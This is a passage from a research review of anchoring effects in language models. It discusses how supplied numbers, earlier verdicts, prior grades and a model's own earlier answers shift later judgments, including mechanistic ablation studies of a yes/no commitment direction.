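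Anchoring depended on whether the question had a real answer, and naming the experiment in the prompt made little difference. On general-knowledge questions the median anchoring index was 0, whether or not the prompt named the study and whatever personality it assigned to the model. On invented quantities the median was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model's estimate was nearly the same as the anchor. Bose's figure for people is about 0.49. Naming the experiment had a much larger effect in a conformity test, where the same model followed a group's obviously wrong answer 83% of the time when the prompt named the experiment and never when it didn't.

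Bose points out that an index near 1 may be reasonable, even though it looks like extreme anchoring. If the prompt asks for the price of a commodity that doesn't exist and mentions one number, that number is the only evidence the model has. The Kalman filter supports this reading. If the quantity doesn't drift, the filter gives new evidence a weight of *w / (w + s)*, where *w* is again the judge's uncertainty and *s* is the noise in the evidence. The weight is close to 0 for a well-known fact, where *w* is close to 0, and approaches 1 for an invented commodity, where *w* is very large. One sensible rule could therefore produce both halves of Bose's result. The rule also predicts intermediate weights when the model has partial knowledge, such as one half when *w* and *s* are equal, but Bose did not include questions of this kind. Without them, and with only one model, the experiment can't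 distinguish bias from good use of scarce evidence.

Earlier work often had the same difficulty. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o questions from a forecasting game, each with a low or a high hint. Of 162 differences between the low-hint and high-hint answers, only 11 went against the direction of the hints. But many hints were worth following, so a shift toward them was not necessarily a bias. For example, one question asked for Tesla's share price the next Tuesday, and the hints were the lowest and highest prices from the previous Tuesday. Lou and Sun found that step-by-step reasoning and instructions to ignore the hint were not enough to remove the effect. They recommended giving the model hints from several angles, which is good advice for a forecaster whether or not the original shift was a bias.

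The defence fails when the number comes from a slot machine. If the model knows that a number is random, *s* is infinite and the number's weight should be 0, however little the model knows about the answer. Irrelevant numbers are therefore a better test of bias than comparison questions, which can imply that the number is a plausible guess. In SynAnchors, the larger models were less susceptible to irrelevant numbers than to any other type of anchor.

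### How the choice of test changes the result

With so many designs available, a researcher can find support for almost any conclusion. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, demonstrated this by running an anchoring experiment in every combination of the following choices:

- nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families
- three system prompts (one asking the model to act like a person, one offering an incentive, and none)
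- three distances between the anchor and the expected answer
- three ways of presenting the anchor (in a comparison, within the question, or in passing)
- five questions
- two rules for outliers (keep them or drop them)

Combining these gives 2,430 versions of the experiment, each with its own anchoring index. The indices ranged from below 0, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. In human studies, they usually fall between 0.3 and 0.6. A researcher who reported only selected versions could claim that models from three companies all anchor like people, or that none of them anchor at all, and readers could not know about the other versions. Running another version with a model takes seconds and costs pennies, far less than with people. Vaccaro therefore argues that researchers should preregister such experiments by publishing their hypotheses, prompts and planned analysis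 before they collect data.

Vaccaro offers the exercise as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether models anchor. The wide range does not mean that the effect is arbitrary. Each version uses a single question, and Bose found that one model's index was about 0 or about 1 depending on whether it knew the answer. Some of the spread must come from real differences like this, and some is probably noise. The index divides by the distance between the anchors, so when they are close together, a small random change in the estimates produces a large index.

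### Random and reliable numbers in current models

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* provides the best evidence on recent models, from a preregistered experiment that describes the same number as either random or reliable. Of the 50 questions, 30 come from SynAnchors. The anchors are the true value multiplied and divided by 1.5, so a true value of 900 has anchors of 1,350 and 600. The table gives the average index on a logarithmic scale, with 95% intervals in brackets.

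| Model | Random number | "Reliable" number | Random number, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.56) | −0.03 (−0.11 to 0.05) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.10) | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.60) | −0.04 (−0.15 to 0.05) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.19) | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.32) | 0.08 (−0.04 to 0.23) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 (−0.21 to 0.16) | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.02) |
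| gpt-oss-120B | 0.04 (−0.92 to 0.97) | −0.02 (−0.85 to 0.49) | 0.20 (0.03 to 0.42) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 (−0.20 to 2.24) | −0.37 (−1.40 to 0.44) | 0.34 (−0.18 to 1.06) |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 hardly changed their answers when the number was described as random, but their indices were close to one half when it was described as reliable. The questions and numbers were the same, so the models responded to the stated source of the number, and fixed answers alone can't explain why the random number had so little effect. Neither kind of number affected the answers of Gemini 3.8 Flash with high reasoning, which may just mean that it could already answer the questions correctly.

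The "reliable" number was always wrong by a factor of 1.5, so following it wasn't necessarily wise. In a pilot with similar questions, 80% of GPT-6.1 Sol's unanchored estimates counted as known answers. If that share was the same in the main experiment and the model had kept every answer it knew, its index on the remaining fifth would have had to average more than 2 to produce the overall 0.43. It probably gave up some correct answers because the prompt called the number reliable.

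The results for gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3-8B are too noisy to interpret. With anchors this close together, a model that doubles its estimate by chance between the low and high conditions gets an index of 0.85 on that question. Bose's 0 for gpt-oss-120B came from medians on familiar facts, while this experiment averaged over questions where the model knew far fewer of the answers. The preregistered tests for a pull toward the random number covered only Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120B, and neither found one. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini knew too many of the pilot answers to qualify, so their figures are only descriptive.

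The study mainly tested whether asking for several estimates and averaging them reduces bias. The model gave five estimates in one response, with a weight for each, and the experimenters took the weighted average. The index for random numbers barely changed in the four configurations where it was already near 0. It fell in Qwen3-8B and rose in gpt-oss-120B, but both changes could easily be due to chance. The study also covered hindsight and several other biases. Of its 45 preregistered tests, only one showed an effect clearly above the threshold for practical importance, and that effect was a larger error when the model was asked for five estimates.

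A follow-up with four models, including Qwen3-8B, found that asking for weights caused some of the harm. On probability problems, asking for weighted estimates raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points compared with asking for unweighted ones. The estimates themselves had become worse, since averaging them without the weights changed the error by only 0.05 points. Five estimates in one response are also a poor substitute for independent guesses, because the model writes the second with the first in its context. If the first estimate pulls the others toward it, averaging removes little of its error.

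### When the number is the model's own

Experiments with numbers supplied by someone else cannot show how a model treats a number it produced itself. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave almost no weight to a number described as random and about half weight to one described as reliable. Its own earlier price for a chair comes with neither description, so the model might treat that price as trustworthy, as irrelevant to the bicycle, or as something to stay consistent with.

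An experimenter can supply a number far from the answer a model would otherwise give, which makes any pull easy to see. The model's own earlier answer to the same item is usually close to what it would say anyway, so its pull is harder to see. If the bicycle's stand-alone price is £100, a pull of 0.2 toward a supplied £150 adds £10, while the same pull toward the model's own earlier £105 adds £1. The earlier answer is also likely to share the model's systematic errors, so agreement with it is weak evidence that either answer is correct.

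Some existing designs come close to testing whether it matters who gave the number, but they don't isolate that effect. In the comparison design, the model's own "higher" or "lower" stays in the context, but the index doesn't separate the effect of that word from that of the number. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines prior scores shown to models that grade. To isolate the effect of authorship, an experimenter would have to show the same number for the same item twice, once as the model's own earlier answer and once as someone else's, and compare the estimates that follow.

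## Does a model's earlier answer pull its judgment of the next item?

If the seller's model prices a chair at £160 and then a bicycle at £112, the chair's price may have raised the bicycle's, or the model might have answered £112 without seeing the chair. A correlation between successive answers doesn't show which is true, because several other things produce the same correlation.

### What a valid test needs

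The order of the items can make consecutive prices similar even if the model judges every item on its merits. If the seller starts in the living room and finishes in the shed, the expensive items come first and the cheap ones last, so high prices follow high prices.

A stable bias can have the same effect. If one model overprices everything and another underprices everything, successive answers will correlate when the two models' data are pooled, even if no answer influences the next. The same could happen with ratings from strict and lenient admissions reviewers.

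A model can also make the same error on related items. A model that overvalues brass will overprice a brass lamp and then a brass candlestick, and it would overprice the candlestick just as much if it had never seen the lamp.

Shuffling the items removes the effect of order, so related items are adjacent only by chance. Comparing each answer with the same model's answer in a fresh context removes the model's general biases and the errors it repeats across similar items. For example, a model that overrates brass overprices the candlestick in both contexts, so the difference between the two prices is the effect of the conversation.

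But a conversation adds more than an earlier answer. It also shows the model other items, a format for its replies and some idea of how strict to be. The strictest test therefore keeps the conversation the same and changes only the earlier answer. If the bicycle comes out at £112 after a chair price of £160, and at £104 in a copy of the conversation where the chair's price is £120, the previous-answer weight is 8/40, or 0.2. Armstrong ran a test of this kind on related yes/no questions, changing a single token of the earlier answer. (Asking the same question twice needs a different comparison, since agreement is then what one would hope for.)

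The drawback is that the experimenter wrote the £120, not the model. Most studies insert the model's "own" answers into the context in this way, and a model may treat them differently from answers it produced. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that telling a model it had taken an action hardly changed its verdict on that action, while placing the action in the model's own turn made the verdict more favourable. The effect was largest when the model had just generated the action. A good test therefore also varies whether the earlier answer appears to come from the model or from someone else.

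Another way to avoid the problem is to ask the model for the chair's price in many separate conversations. The answers will all be the model's own and will vary at random, some nearer £160 and some nearer £120. Asking about the bicycle next in each conversation shows whether the difference carries over.

### A history of yes/no verdicts

The largest experiment on how a history of earlier judgments affects the next one is *AMEL* (accumulated message effects on LLM judgments), which Sid-Ali Temkit ran in 2026 and published through the GitHub account chutapp. Twelve models answered yes/no questions about whether code is ready for production, whether an online comment is appropriate, and whether a meal is a healthy choice. Each of these three areas had 21 test items, about a third clearly good, a third clearly bad and a third ambiguous.

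Temkit had the models judge each item both in a fresh context and after a conversation containing 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier items with their verdicts. The verdicts were 90% "no" in some conversations, 90% "yes" in others, and evenly split in the rest. Temkit supplied these verdicts, which were accurate, with "no" for bad code and "yes" for good code. The models ranged from Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024, to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Temkit repeated each combination up to ten times, making 84,088 calls in total.

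The history changed a model's usual verdict in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history. Chance can't explain most of these changes. In about 88% of the cases that Temkit sorted by uncertainty, the model had given the same answer every time in a fresh context. Even if half of the other 12% had switched at random, only 6% of the cases would have changed.

The shift was larger when the model was uncertain. It averaged 4 percentage points where the model's fresh answers had all agreed, and 13 points where they had been most divided. The slot-machine numbers in Owusu and Feldman's experiment also had more effect on uncertain models. Temkit reports a correlation of 0.47 between a model's uncertainty about an item and the size of the shift regardless of direction, but part of that correlation is noise, because two batches of ten answers from a model evenly split on an item will differ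 by about 18 points on average even without any history.

Long histories had no more effect than short ones. The fitted trend amounts to only 0.2 points over 45 additional turns.

The scoring program left out answers that were neither a clear "yes" nor a clear "no". These made up 9.7% of answers in fresh contexts and 6% to 7% after a history. Under the most unfavourable assumption about the missing answers, the average effect shrinks from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.025, though it's hard to see why all of them would fit that assumption.

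### Which way did the verdicts move?

Temkit's text describes the effect as assimilation, in which models shift toward the prevailing verdict in the conversation, and says negative histories have a stronger effect than positive ones. The project page at chutapp, which summarises an earlier version with eleven models, has the heading "Assimilation, not contrast". However, some of the study's own figures suggest the opposite.

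The study scores each shift as

*score = rate of the prevailing verdict after the history − rate of that verdict in a fresh context*

After mostly-"no" histories, the score counts "no" answers. It averaged −10.7 points, which means that "no" became less common. After mostly-"yes" histories, it averaged +4.9 points, which means that "yes" became more common. Taken at face value, both kinds of history made the models say "yes" more often, and the mostly-"no" histories had the larger effect.

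Raw counts in an appendix contradict the reading that the score counts "yes" answers in every condition. Under that reading, −10.7 would mean fewer "yes" answers after mostly-"no" histories, so the results would fit assimilation and the text would be right. The counts cover five ambiguous comments that GPT-4.1 Nano judged, including "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard. Who approved this?" In a fresh context, the model called each comment inappropriate ten times out of ten. After ten turns of mostly negative verdicts, it called each one appropriate ten times out of ten, and the study scored this change as −1.

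The token probabilities agree with the counts. For code review, Temkit recorded the probability GPT-4.1 Nano assigned to "yes" as the first word of its answer. The average was 0.13 in a fresh context, and it rose after both mostly-"no" and mostly-"yes" histories. This low baseline also limits what the scores can mean. In a separate check on the same model and code, with less randomness in word choice, the score after mostly-"no" histories was −28 points. A drop that large is possible for a "no" rate but not for a "yes" rate that starts near 13%.

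The evidence suggests that GPT-4.1 Nano answered "no" less often after mostly-"no" histories, at least in code review. It is weaker for the other models, because the five comments are the most extreme ambiguous cases from one model, and elsewhere the direction depends on whether the analysis used the formula as the study states it. If it did, some of the labels are reversed. Temkit calls Qwen3 4B "contrarian" because its average score was positive, but under that formula a positive score means that a model conformed. The project's data format records each answer with its item and history, so counting the "no" answers would settle the direction. For now, AMEL is good evidence that a history changes verdicts, but not that it pulls them toward the earlier ones.

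Much of the shift may not depend on which way the earlier verdicts went. A balanced history has no prevailing verdict, so it is less clear which answer its score counts. For GPT-4.1 Nano's code reviews, the score after a balanced history was −30 points, and by the same arithmetic it must have counted "no" answers. A balanced history therefore seems to have made "no" less common too. When Temkit replaced the 50 earlier judgments with 50 trivia questions, such as the capital of France, the score was only −5 points. For Llama 3.2 3B, the score was −45 points after balanced judgments and −18 after trivia.

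These figures also cast doubt on Temkit's conclusion that five one-sided verdicts have their full effect wherever they appear in a long conversation. Temkit placed five mostly-"no" turns at the start, at the end or throughout a 50-turn history whose other 45 turns were balanced. For the same two models and the same code, the scores were −36, −39 and −38 points, respectively. Fifty balanced turns with no one-sided ones give an average of about −38, so the five turns may have had no effect.

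One possible explanation is that the model learns what standard to apply from the earlier conversation. Temkit considered a third of the code samples clearly good, yet GPT-4.1 Nano's average probability of approving one was only 0.13 in a fresh context. Reading a few examples in which good code gets a "yes" might correct this severity. If so, the verdicts given in a fresh context were less accurate, and moving away from them was not a bias.

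Temkit also reversed the question to "Should this code be rejected?", which could have shown whether a history makes models more lenient or just more likely to answer "yes". But the comparison covers only the sizes of the shifts, not their directions, and the differences could easily be due to chance.

### Batches in which the model writes its own history

In one part of AMEL, GPT-4.1 Nano, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3.5 4B each judged all 21 items of an area in a single conversation, so the earlier verdicts were their own. When the clearly good items came first, the ambiguous ones next and the clearly bad ones last, the rate of "no" rose from 7% near the start to 100% by position 14. Temkit suggests that the models' own answers created an increasingly biased context. But the clearly bad items begin at position 14, and a model that judged every item in a fresh context could show the same rise,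 as Temkit acknowledges in the appendix.

For batches, Temkit recommends mixing good and bad items. Mixing removed the climb, but it would have done so even for a model with no carry-over. Comparing scores with those from fresh contexts is more informative. Mixed batches scored an average of 11.6 points lower than fresh contexts, while sorted batches scored only 1.5 points lower. Opposite shifts in different parts of the sorted batches may have cancelled out, so sorting isn't necessarily better, but the case for mixing is weak. Temkit's first recommendation, a fresh context for every item, costs more but rules out carry-over.

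Fresh contexts also did better in a study of student coursework, *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026). A model graded submissions from advanced software engineering courses either independently or in one running chat, in ascending or descending order. The running chat changed the grades significantly. On one measure of accuracy, Hit@20%, independent grading scored 41.67%, ascending order 33.33% and descending order 25%. These scores match 5/12, 4/12 and 3/12, which suggests a small number of submissions, so the ranking may not be reliable. The difference between independent and running-chat grades also doesn't show whether each grade moved toward the previous one.

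### Grading with an earlier score in view

The software that runs an automatic grader often leaves an earlier score in the grader's prompt. For example, it may send a draft to a model for grading, return the draft for revision if the grade is too low, and then request a new grade with the old one still in the prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* tested the effect of such a score in 192,000 attempted evaluations, of which 185,271 gave a usable result.

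Eight models graded 20 fixed texts on a scale from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers that GPT-5.2 had written to be competent but not exceptional. The models saw each text on its own, with a note that it was a revision, and with a note that also gave an attempt number and a prior score. The prior score was a random number below 4, but nothing in the prompt revealed this. The table compares the grades given when the note included a prior score with the grades given to the text on its own.

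| Model | Change in score | 95% interval | Change in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
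| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to 0.038 | +4.2 |

The first three models date from 2025 and the rest from 2024. Scores fell for all eight models, though barely for the last two. The effect was weakest for code reviews, averaging −0.05, compared with about −0.3 for the other kinds of text.

Because every prior score was below the pass mark, these results can't distinguish a pull toward the prior score from harsher grading of work that has already failed once. A prior score of 5 would distinguish them, since a pull toward it would raise the grade. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the score from that of the rest of the note, because the plain revision note had no attempt number. It tests self-anchoring only indirectly, since the prompt presented the score as an earlier judgment of the same work but didn't attribute it to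 the model.

When GPT-4.1 scored one creative text without a note giving a prior score, it assigned a probability of 0.93 to 5 as the first digit of its score. With the note, the probability of a 4 rose to almost 1, and it was nearly the same whether the prior score was 1 or 3.9. The experimenters call this pattern threshold-like because the presence of the note changes the score, while the number in it makes little difference. Of three Llama models they tested in the same way, only the smallest showed a similar pattern, and it was much weaker.

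GPT-4.1 showed a threshold on one text, but its grades for a summary shifted in proportion to the prior score. They averaged 4.25 without a note and 3.82 with one, and each additional point of prior score raised the grade by 0.27, which is an anchoring index of 0.27. The prior scores in this test averaged 2.48, or 1.77 below the average grade without a note, so ordinary anchoring predicts a drop of 0.27 × 1.77, or 0.48. The actual drop was close to that, at 0.43.

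The continuous shift that Temkit reports in AMEL is compatible with the threshold in the grading experiments because the two terms describe different things. Temkit uses "continuous" to mean that the probability of "yes" moved, rather than a few borderline verdicts flipping while the probabilities stayed almost the same. The grading experimenters use "threshold" to mean that a more extreme number had no greater effect. GPT-4.1's probabilities also moved, and a longer history had no greater effect in AMEL.

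The experimenters tried two remedies on the summary. A warning to disregard prior scores and revision notes brought the anchoring index to about 0, but the grade still fell by 0.46. Requiring step-by-step analysis of each criterion made matters worse, with an index of 0.51 and a drop of 0.63. The warning seems to have stopped GPT-4.1 from using the prior score, but not from marking down a revised text.

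### Wrong labels on real messages

The same study also used 441 messages from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance with rules. An older program, built on Llama 3 8B, had put each message into one of three categories and, according to human labels, had classified 219 correctly. GPT-4.1 judged the messages again, either with or without being shown an earlier label.

The older program had mislabeled 222 messages. GPT-4.1 labeled 48 of them (21.62%) correctly when the prompt included no label, but only 25 (11.26%) when it included the program's wrong label. For the 219 messages that the program had labeled correctly, the experimenters picked one of the two wrong labels at random and presented it as the earlier judgment. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these messages fell from 76% to 68%. It switched to the wrong label in the prompt on 17 of the 167 messages that it had judged correctly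 when no label was shown.

The warning worked better here. With it, GPT-4.1 was 74% accurate on the 219 messages whether or not it saw a wrong label, and only 7 of 163 correct judgments changed to that label. Step-by-step analysis was less effective, and 20 of 149 correct judgments changed. A remedy that works on categories may therefore fail on numerical grades, even for the same model.

Every label that GPT-4.1 saw was wrong, so the experiment measures how much an earlier judgment can reduce accuracy but not how much it can improve it. Without labels, GPT-4.1 was no more accurate than the older program it was checking. It judged 48 messages correctly in the first group and 167 in the second, or 49% of all 441, while the program judged 50% correctly. In actual use, half of the labels would have been correct, and a judge that gave them some weight might have done better than one that ignored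 them.

### Estimating lengths, distances and durations

Ma and colleagues gave nine models, including GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, series of items to estimate, with recent items and the model's own answers to them in the context. The models estimated the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two line lengths, the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path, and the duration of a conversation from its transcript. The items came from three overlapping ranges, so the same value could appear among mostly smaller or mostly larger ones.

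Ma and colleagues compared the answers with three kinds of simulated observer. A linear observer's estimate is a straight-line function of the true value. A static Bayesian observer averages the current item with a fixed expectation. The third observer is the Kalman filter, which here uses the current item in place of the outcome, and each estimate becomes the expectation for the next item. For example, if the expectation for a ratio of two lines is 0.3, the true ratio is 0.5 and the weight on the current item is 0.8, the estimate is 0.3 + 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.46. This is a little too low because the earlier ratios were smaller.

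The first two observers are hard to distinguish by their answers. With a fixed expectation of 0.3 and the same weight of 0.8, the static Bayesian estimate is always 0.8 times the true value plus 0.06, so it also follows a straight line. Answers that lean toward the middle of the range can therefore come from a fixed rule, without any carry-over from recent items. More accurate models generally fitted the Bayesian observers better, especially when the items were images, but that comparison uses the best-fitting Bayesian observer, whether it is static or updates with every item.

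For stronger evidence, Ma and colleagues tested whether each model relied more on its expectation when it should. They blurred the images, warned the model about noise, gave it a range of earlier values, or extended the history to 20 items. They made five such changes in each of three tasks, scoring each change 1 if the model shifted in the right direction, −1 if it shifted in the opposite direction, and 0 if it almost ignored the current item. GPT-5 Mini scored 11.9 out of a possible 15 and Llama 4 Maverick 10.9, while the other seven models scored between 0.7 and 6.8 (the published scores are averages over resampled data). Scores within about 8 of zero would not be unusual if the direction of each shift were random, so the seven lower scores are weak evidence individually, although all nine scores are positive. Only the longer history directly tests how models use earlier items.

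Giving the models a range of earlier values in the prompt made their answers much less like those of the trial-by-trial observer. The models may have based their expectation on the stated range instead of on recent items, much as Matthews and Stewart's participants switched to using the true price of the last shoe once they could see it. Stating a range isn't a dependable remedy, because a deliberately misleading one increased the models' errors.

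Even a perfect fit to the Kalman filter would not be evidence of self-anchoring, because the filter updates its estimate from earlier items, not earlier answers. Suppose the filter's estimate is 0.46, but the model happens to answer 0.52. The filter still carries 0.46 forward as its expectation. A self-anchoring model would carry forward some of the extra 0.06, so its next answer would tend to be too high. Adding the previous answer to the equation, as Matthews and Stewart did for chairs and shoes, would show whether the models' chance deviations carry over in this way.

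## What inside the model carries an earlier answer forward?

The experiments described so far changed what a model reads and recorded what it answered. With open-weight models, researchers can also inspect and alter the model's internal numbers while it runs. Armstrong did this to trace one earlier answer from where the model reads it to its effect on the next answer.

### Two conversations that differ by one word

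Armstrong wrote six yes/no questions for each of four kinds of thing: activities, foods, animals and social groups. The questions for chess include "Is chess a sport?", "Is chess physically demanding?" and "Is chess mainly a hobby?" Each kind has 30 examples, for a total of 120 entities. Asking every pair of questions about each entity in both orders gives 3,600 ordered pairs.

Each conversation contains a first question, a one-word answer in the model's turn, and a second question. Armstrong supplied the first answer, which is Yes in one version and No in the other. The versions are otherwise identical, so any difference in the second answer comes from that word. Of the 22 models, 14 date from 2024 (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and version 0.3 of Mistral 7B) and eight are Qwen3 models from 2025. Three of the 22 are base models, and the other 19 were trained further to follow instructions.

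Armstrong measures the second answer in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". The coupling is the log-odds after a first answer of Yes minus the log-odds after a first answer of No. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance of "yes" to "Is chess physically demanding?" after saying that chess is a sport, and 25% after denying it. The log-odds are ln(40/60) = −0.41 and ln(25/75) = −1.10, so the coupling is 0.69, and the odds of "yes" are twice as high after a Yes as after a No. A negative coupling means that a second "yes" is less likely after a Yes than after a No.

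Log-odds can make a trivial change look large. A rise from 99% to 99.5% doubles the odds, but the model would say "yes" almost every time in both cases. Such near-certainty is common. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, found that Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, one of Armstrong's models, was nearly certain of its answers in 17 of 18 question pairs. Kang therefore warns against treating a model's next-token probabilities like the spread of answers in a survey without first checking that they vary enough. In Armstrong's study, instruction-tuned models were at least 99% certain of about two thirds of their second answers when the second question was asked alone. The effect was still visible in ordinary probabilities, where changing the first answer moved the chance of "yes" by 6 to 22 percentage points on average in 21 of the models, and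 by 71 points in the tiny Qwen3-0.6B.

In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, most couplings were negative, meaning that the shift was away from the first answer. Some negative couplings are sensible, since someone who calls a tomato a fruit has a reason not to call it a vegetable. The main prompt also asked the model to answer as "a randomly selected adult" in an opinion survey, so the first answer is evidence about which adult the model is supposed to be.

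But good use of evidence can't explain all the negative couplings. About a sixth of the pairs combine two favourable judgments of a social group, such as that most nurses are honest and that most are trustworthy. A respondent who agrees with one should be more likely to agree with the other. Yet only 12% of all couplings in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 were positive, so a Yes to one favourable judgment must sometimes have made a Yes to another less likely.

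People's answers to related questions can move closer together. Kang cites a 1997 Gallup poll that asked half its respondents about Bill Clinton first and the other half about Al Gore first. When the question about each man came first, 50% of respondents called Clinton honest and 68% called Gore honest. When it came second, the figures were 57% and 60%, so the gap shrank from 18 points to 3.

### One direction for yes and no

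At each token, a model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads this list and adds to it, and the final version determines the next word. A list of numbers can be treated as a point in space, so the difference between two lists is a direction.

Armstrong recorded the residual stream at the first answer and subtracted the No version from the Yes version. Armstrong calls the difference the question's commitment direction, and it can be computed before the model sees any second question. Cosine similarity compares two such directions: it is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

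This similarity predicted the coupling between two questions. On entities that Armstrong had not used to choose the layer, the rank correlation between similarity and coupling ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across the models and tended to be higher in larger ones. Similar wording explains only part of this correlation, which was still 0.27 to 0.68 after Armstrong controlled for the similarity of the questions' text and of the model's states before the answer. The correlation was weaker when the model was less certain, averaging 0.53 for second answers below 90% certainty and 0.75 for those above 99%.

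Averaging the commitment directions over all the questions gives one shared direction for each model. Armstrong tested whether the coupling depends on this direction by ablating it, which means disabling it to see what changes. Armstrong replaced the residual stream's value along the direction with its average value in ordinary text, at every token and across a band of layers. This left at most 15% of the coupling in any model, while ablating a random direction in the instruction-tuned models left between 75% and 106%. The results were similar for uncertain and nearly certain answers, so extreme log-odds do not explain the effect.

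The shared direction may be less specific than the word "commitment" suggests. Armstrong computed it from conversations that differ only in Yes or No, and averaged it over questions about chess, tomatoes, penguins and politicians, so it probably captures little more than the model's record of having read a yes or a no. If ablation erases that record, the coupling will disappear whether the model was using the answer as evidence or was biased by it. The experiment therefore shows where the information is, but not that the model has a special mechanism for agreeing with itself.

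### How the second question uses the first answer

Attention heads copy information from the residual stream of earlier tokens to that of later ones. Armstrong ranked the heads by their estimated contribution to the coupling, then copied the outputs of the top ten from the Yes conversation into the No conversation. If those heads carry the whole effect, the second answer should change as if the first had been Yes.

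| Model | Positive couplings | Similarity–coupling correlation | Coupling left after ablation | Coupling carried by ten heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 100% | 0.43 | 6% | 106% |
| Qwen3-4B, base | 74% | 0.45 | −15% | 134% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52% | 0.72 | 3% | 69% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 12% | 0.54 | 3% | 124% |
| Qwen3-32B | 47% | 0.83 | 7% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19% | 0.70 | 2% | 79% |
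| Llama 3.1 70B | 36% | 0.85 | 10% | 40% |

In the base models and the smallest instruction-tuned ones, the top ten attention heads account for 100% or more of the coupling. A figure above 100% means that the other heads together reduce the coupling. In the two largest models, the top ten account for only 28% and 40%, because many more heads read the earlier answer.

The second question largely determines the sign of the coupling. Armstrong pushed the residual stream a fixed distance toward Yes along the shared direction and measured how the answer to each second question changed. The size and sign of this change predicted the coupling in nearly every model tested, but the strength of the first answer's mark along the direction did not. The push made "yes" less likely for 0%, 0% and 21% of questions in the three base models, and for 49%, 14% and 43% in their instruction-tuned counterparts.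 In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later release built on one of the same base models, it did so for 96%.

The system prompt can reverse the sign of the coupling without any change in training. When Armstrong told Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that it was a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent, the share of positive couplings rose from 12% to 81%. The ten heads that had carried the effect under the survey prompt now worked against it. The other five models tested with both prompts changed much less and mostly used the same heads under each. Still, an experiment with a single system prompt can't establish whether a model generally moves toward its earlier answers or away from them.

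### The side effects of removing it

If one direction carries the effect, a developer might want to delete it permanently. Armstrong measured the side effects of deleting it partly by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity rose by 9% or less in 14 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, but by 81% in Qwen3-32B and to 15 times its normal level in Gemma 2 27B. Gemma 2 27B also lost 23 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

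Most of the damage came from changing the internal values at the first token of the text. Many models direct much of their attention to that token, whatever it is, and changing its unusually large values disrupts everything that follows. When Armstrong left those values unchanged, perplexity rose by at most 1.3% in 18 models and by 10% in Gemma 2 27B, and the coupling stayed just as low.

Even then, the ablation changed some answers to questions asked alone, with no earlier answer to carry over. Sixteen models kept at least 90% of these answers, but Qwen3-4B kept only 66% and Qwen3-1.7B only 60%. Armstrong suggests that the direction also carries part of a model's general tendency to say yes or no. The study doesn't test tasks where later answers ought to agree with earlier ones, such as a long calculation, and Armstrong advises against using the ablation in practice without checking it on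 the intended task.

### What one-word forced answers leave out

About two thirds of the comparisons include a first answer that the model would give at most once in a hundred tries. This is because two thirds of the stand-alone answers were at least 99% certain, and every question appears first as often as it appears second.

Models can treat forced answers differently from their own. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five older models read replies written by themselves and by each other. Each model was more confident about the next token when reading its own text. This difference in confidence was near zero in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. Part of it depended on an internal signal of how surprising the latest token was, and a forced "No" to "Is chess a game?" would be very surprising. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness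 in Large Language Models* (2026), experimenters put a random word in a model's turn and asked whether it had meant to say it. By default the model called the word an accident, but it said the word was intentional if the experimenters had planted the corresponding concept in its earlier internal states. Forced answers may therefore have a weaker or different effect than a model's own answers.

The models also could not write out any reasoning before the second answer, because Armstrong required one word and turned off Qwen3's reasoning. Letting a model write freely can affect whether it changes its answer. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) challenges models on answers they have given. OLMo-2 7B never changed its answer when the experimenters supplied the beginning of its reply, so they had to let it write freely to study when it did.

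Finally, both questions always concerned the same entity. Whether chess is a sport has some bearing on whether it is demanding, but the price of a lamp is almost no help in estimating the price of a bicycle. Armstrong's results don't show whether the same direction would affect an answer about an unrelated item, or whether numerical answers produce a similar direction.

### Are supplied numbers carried in the same way?

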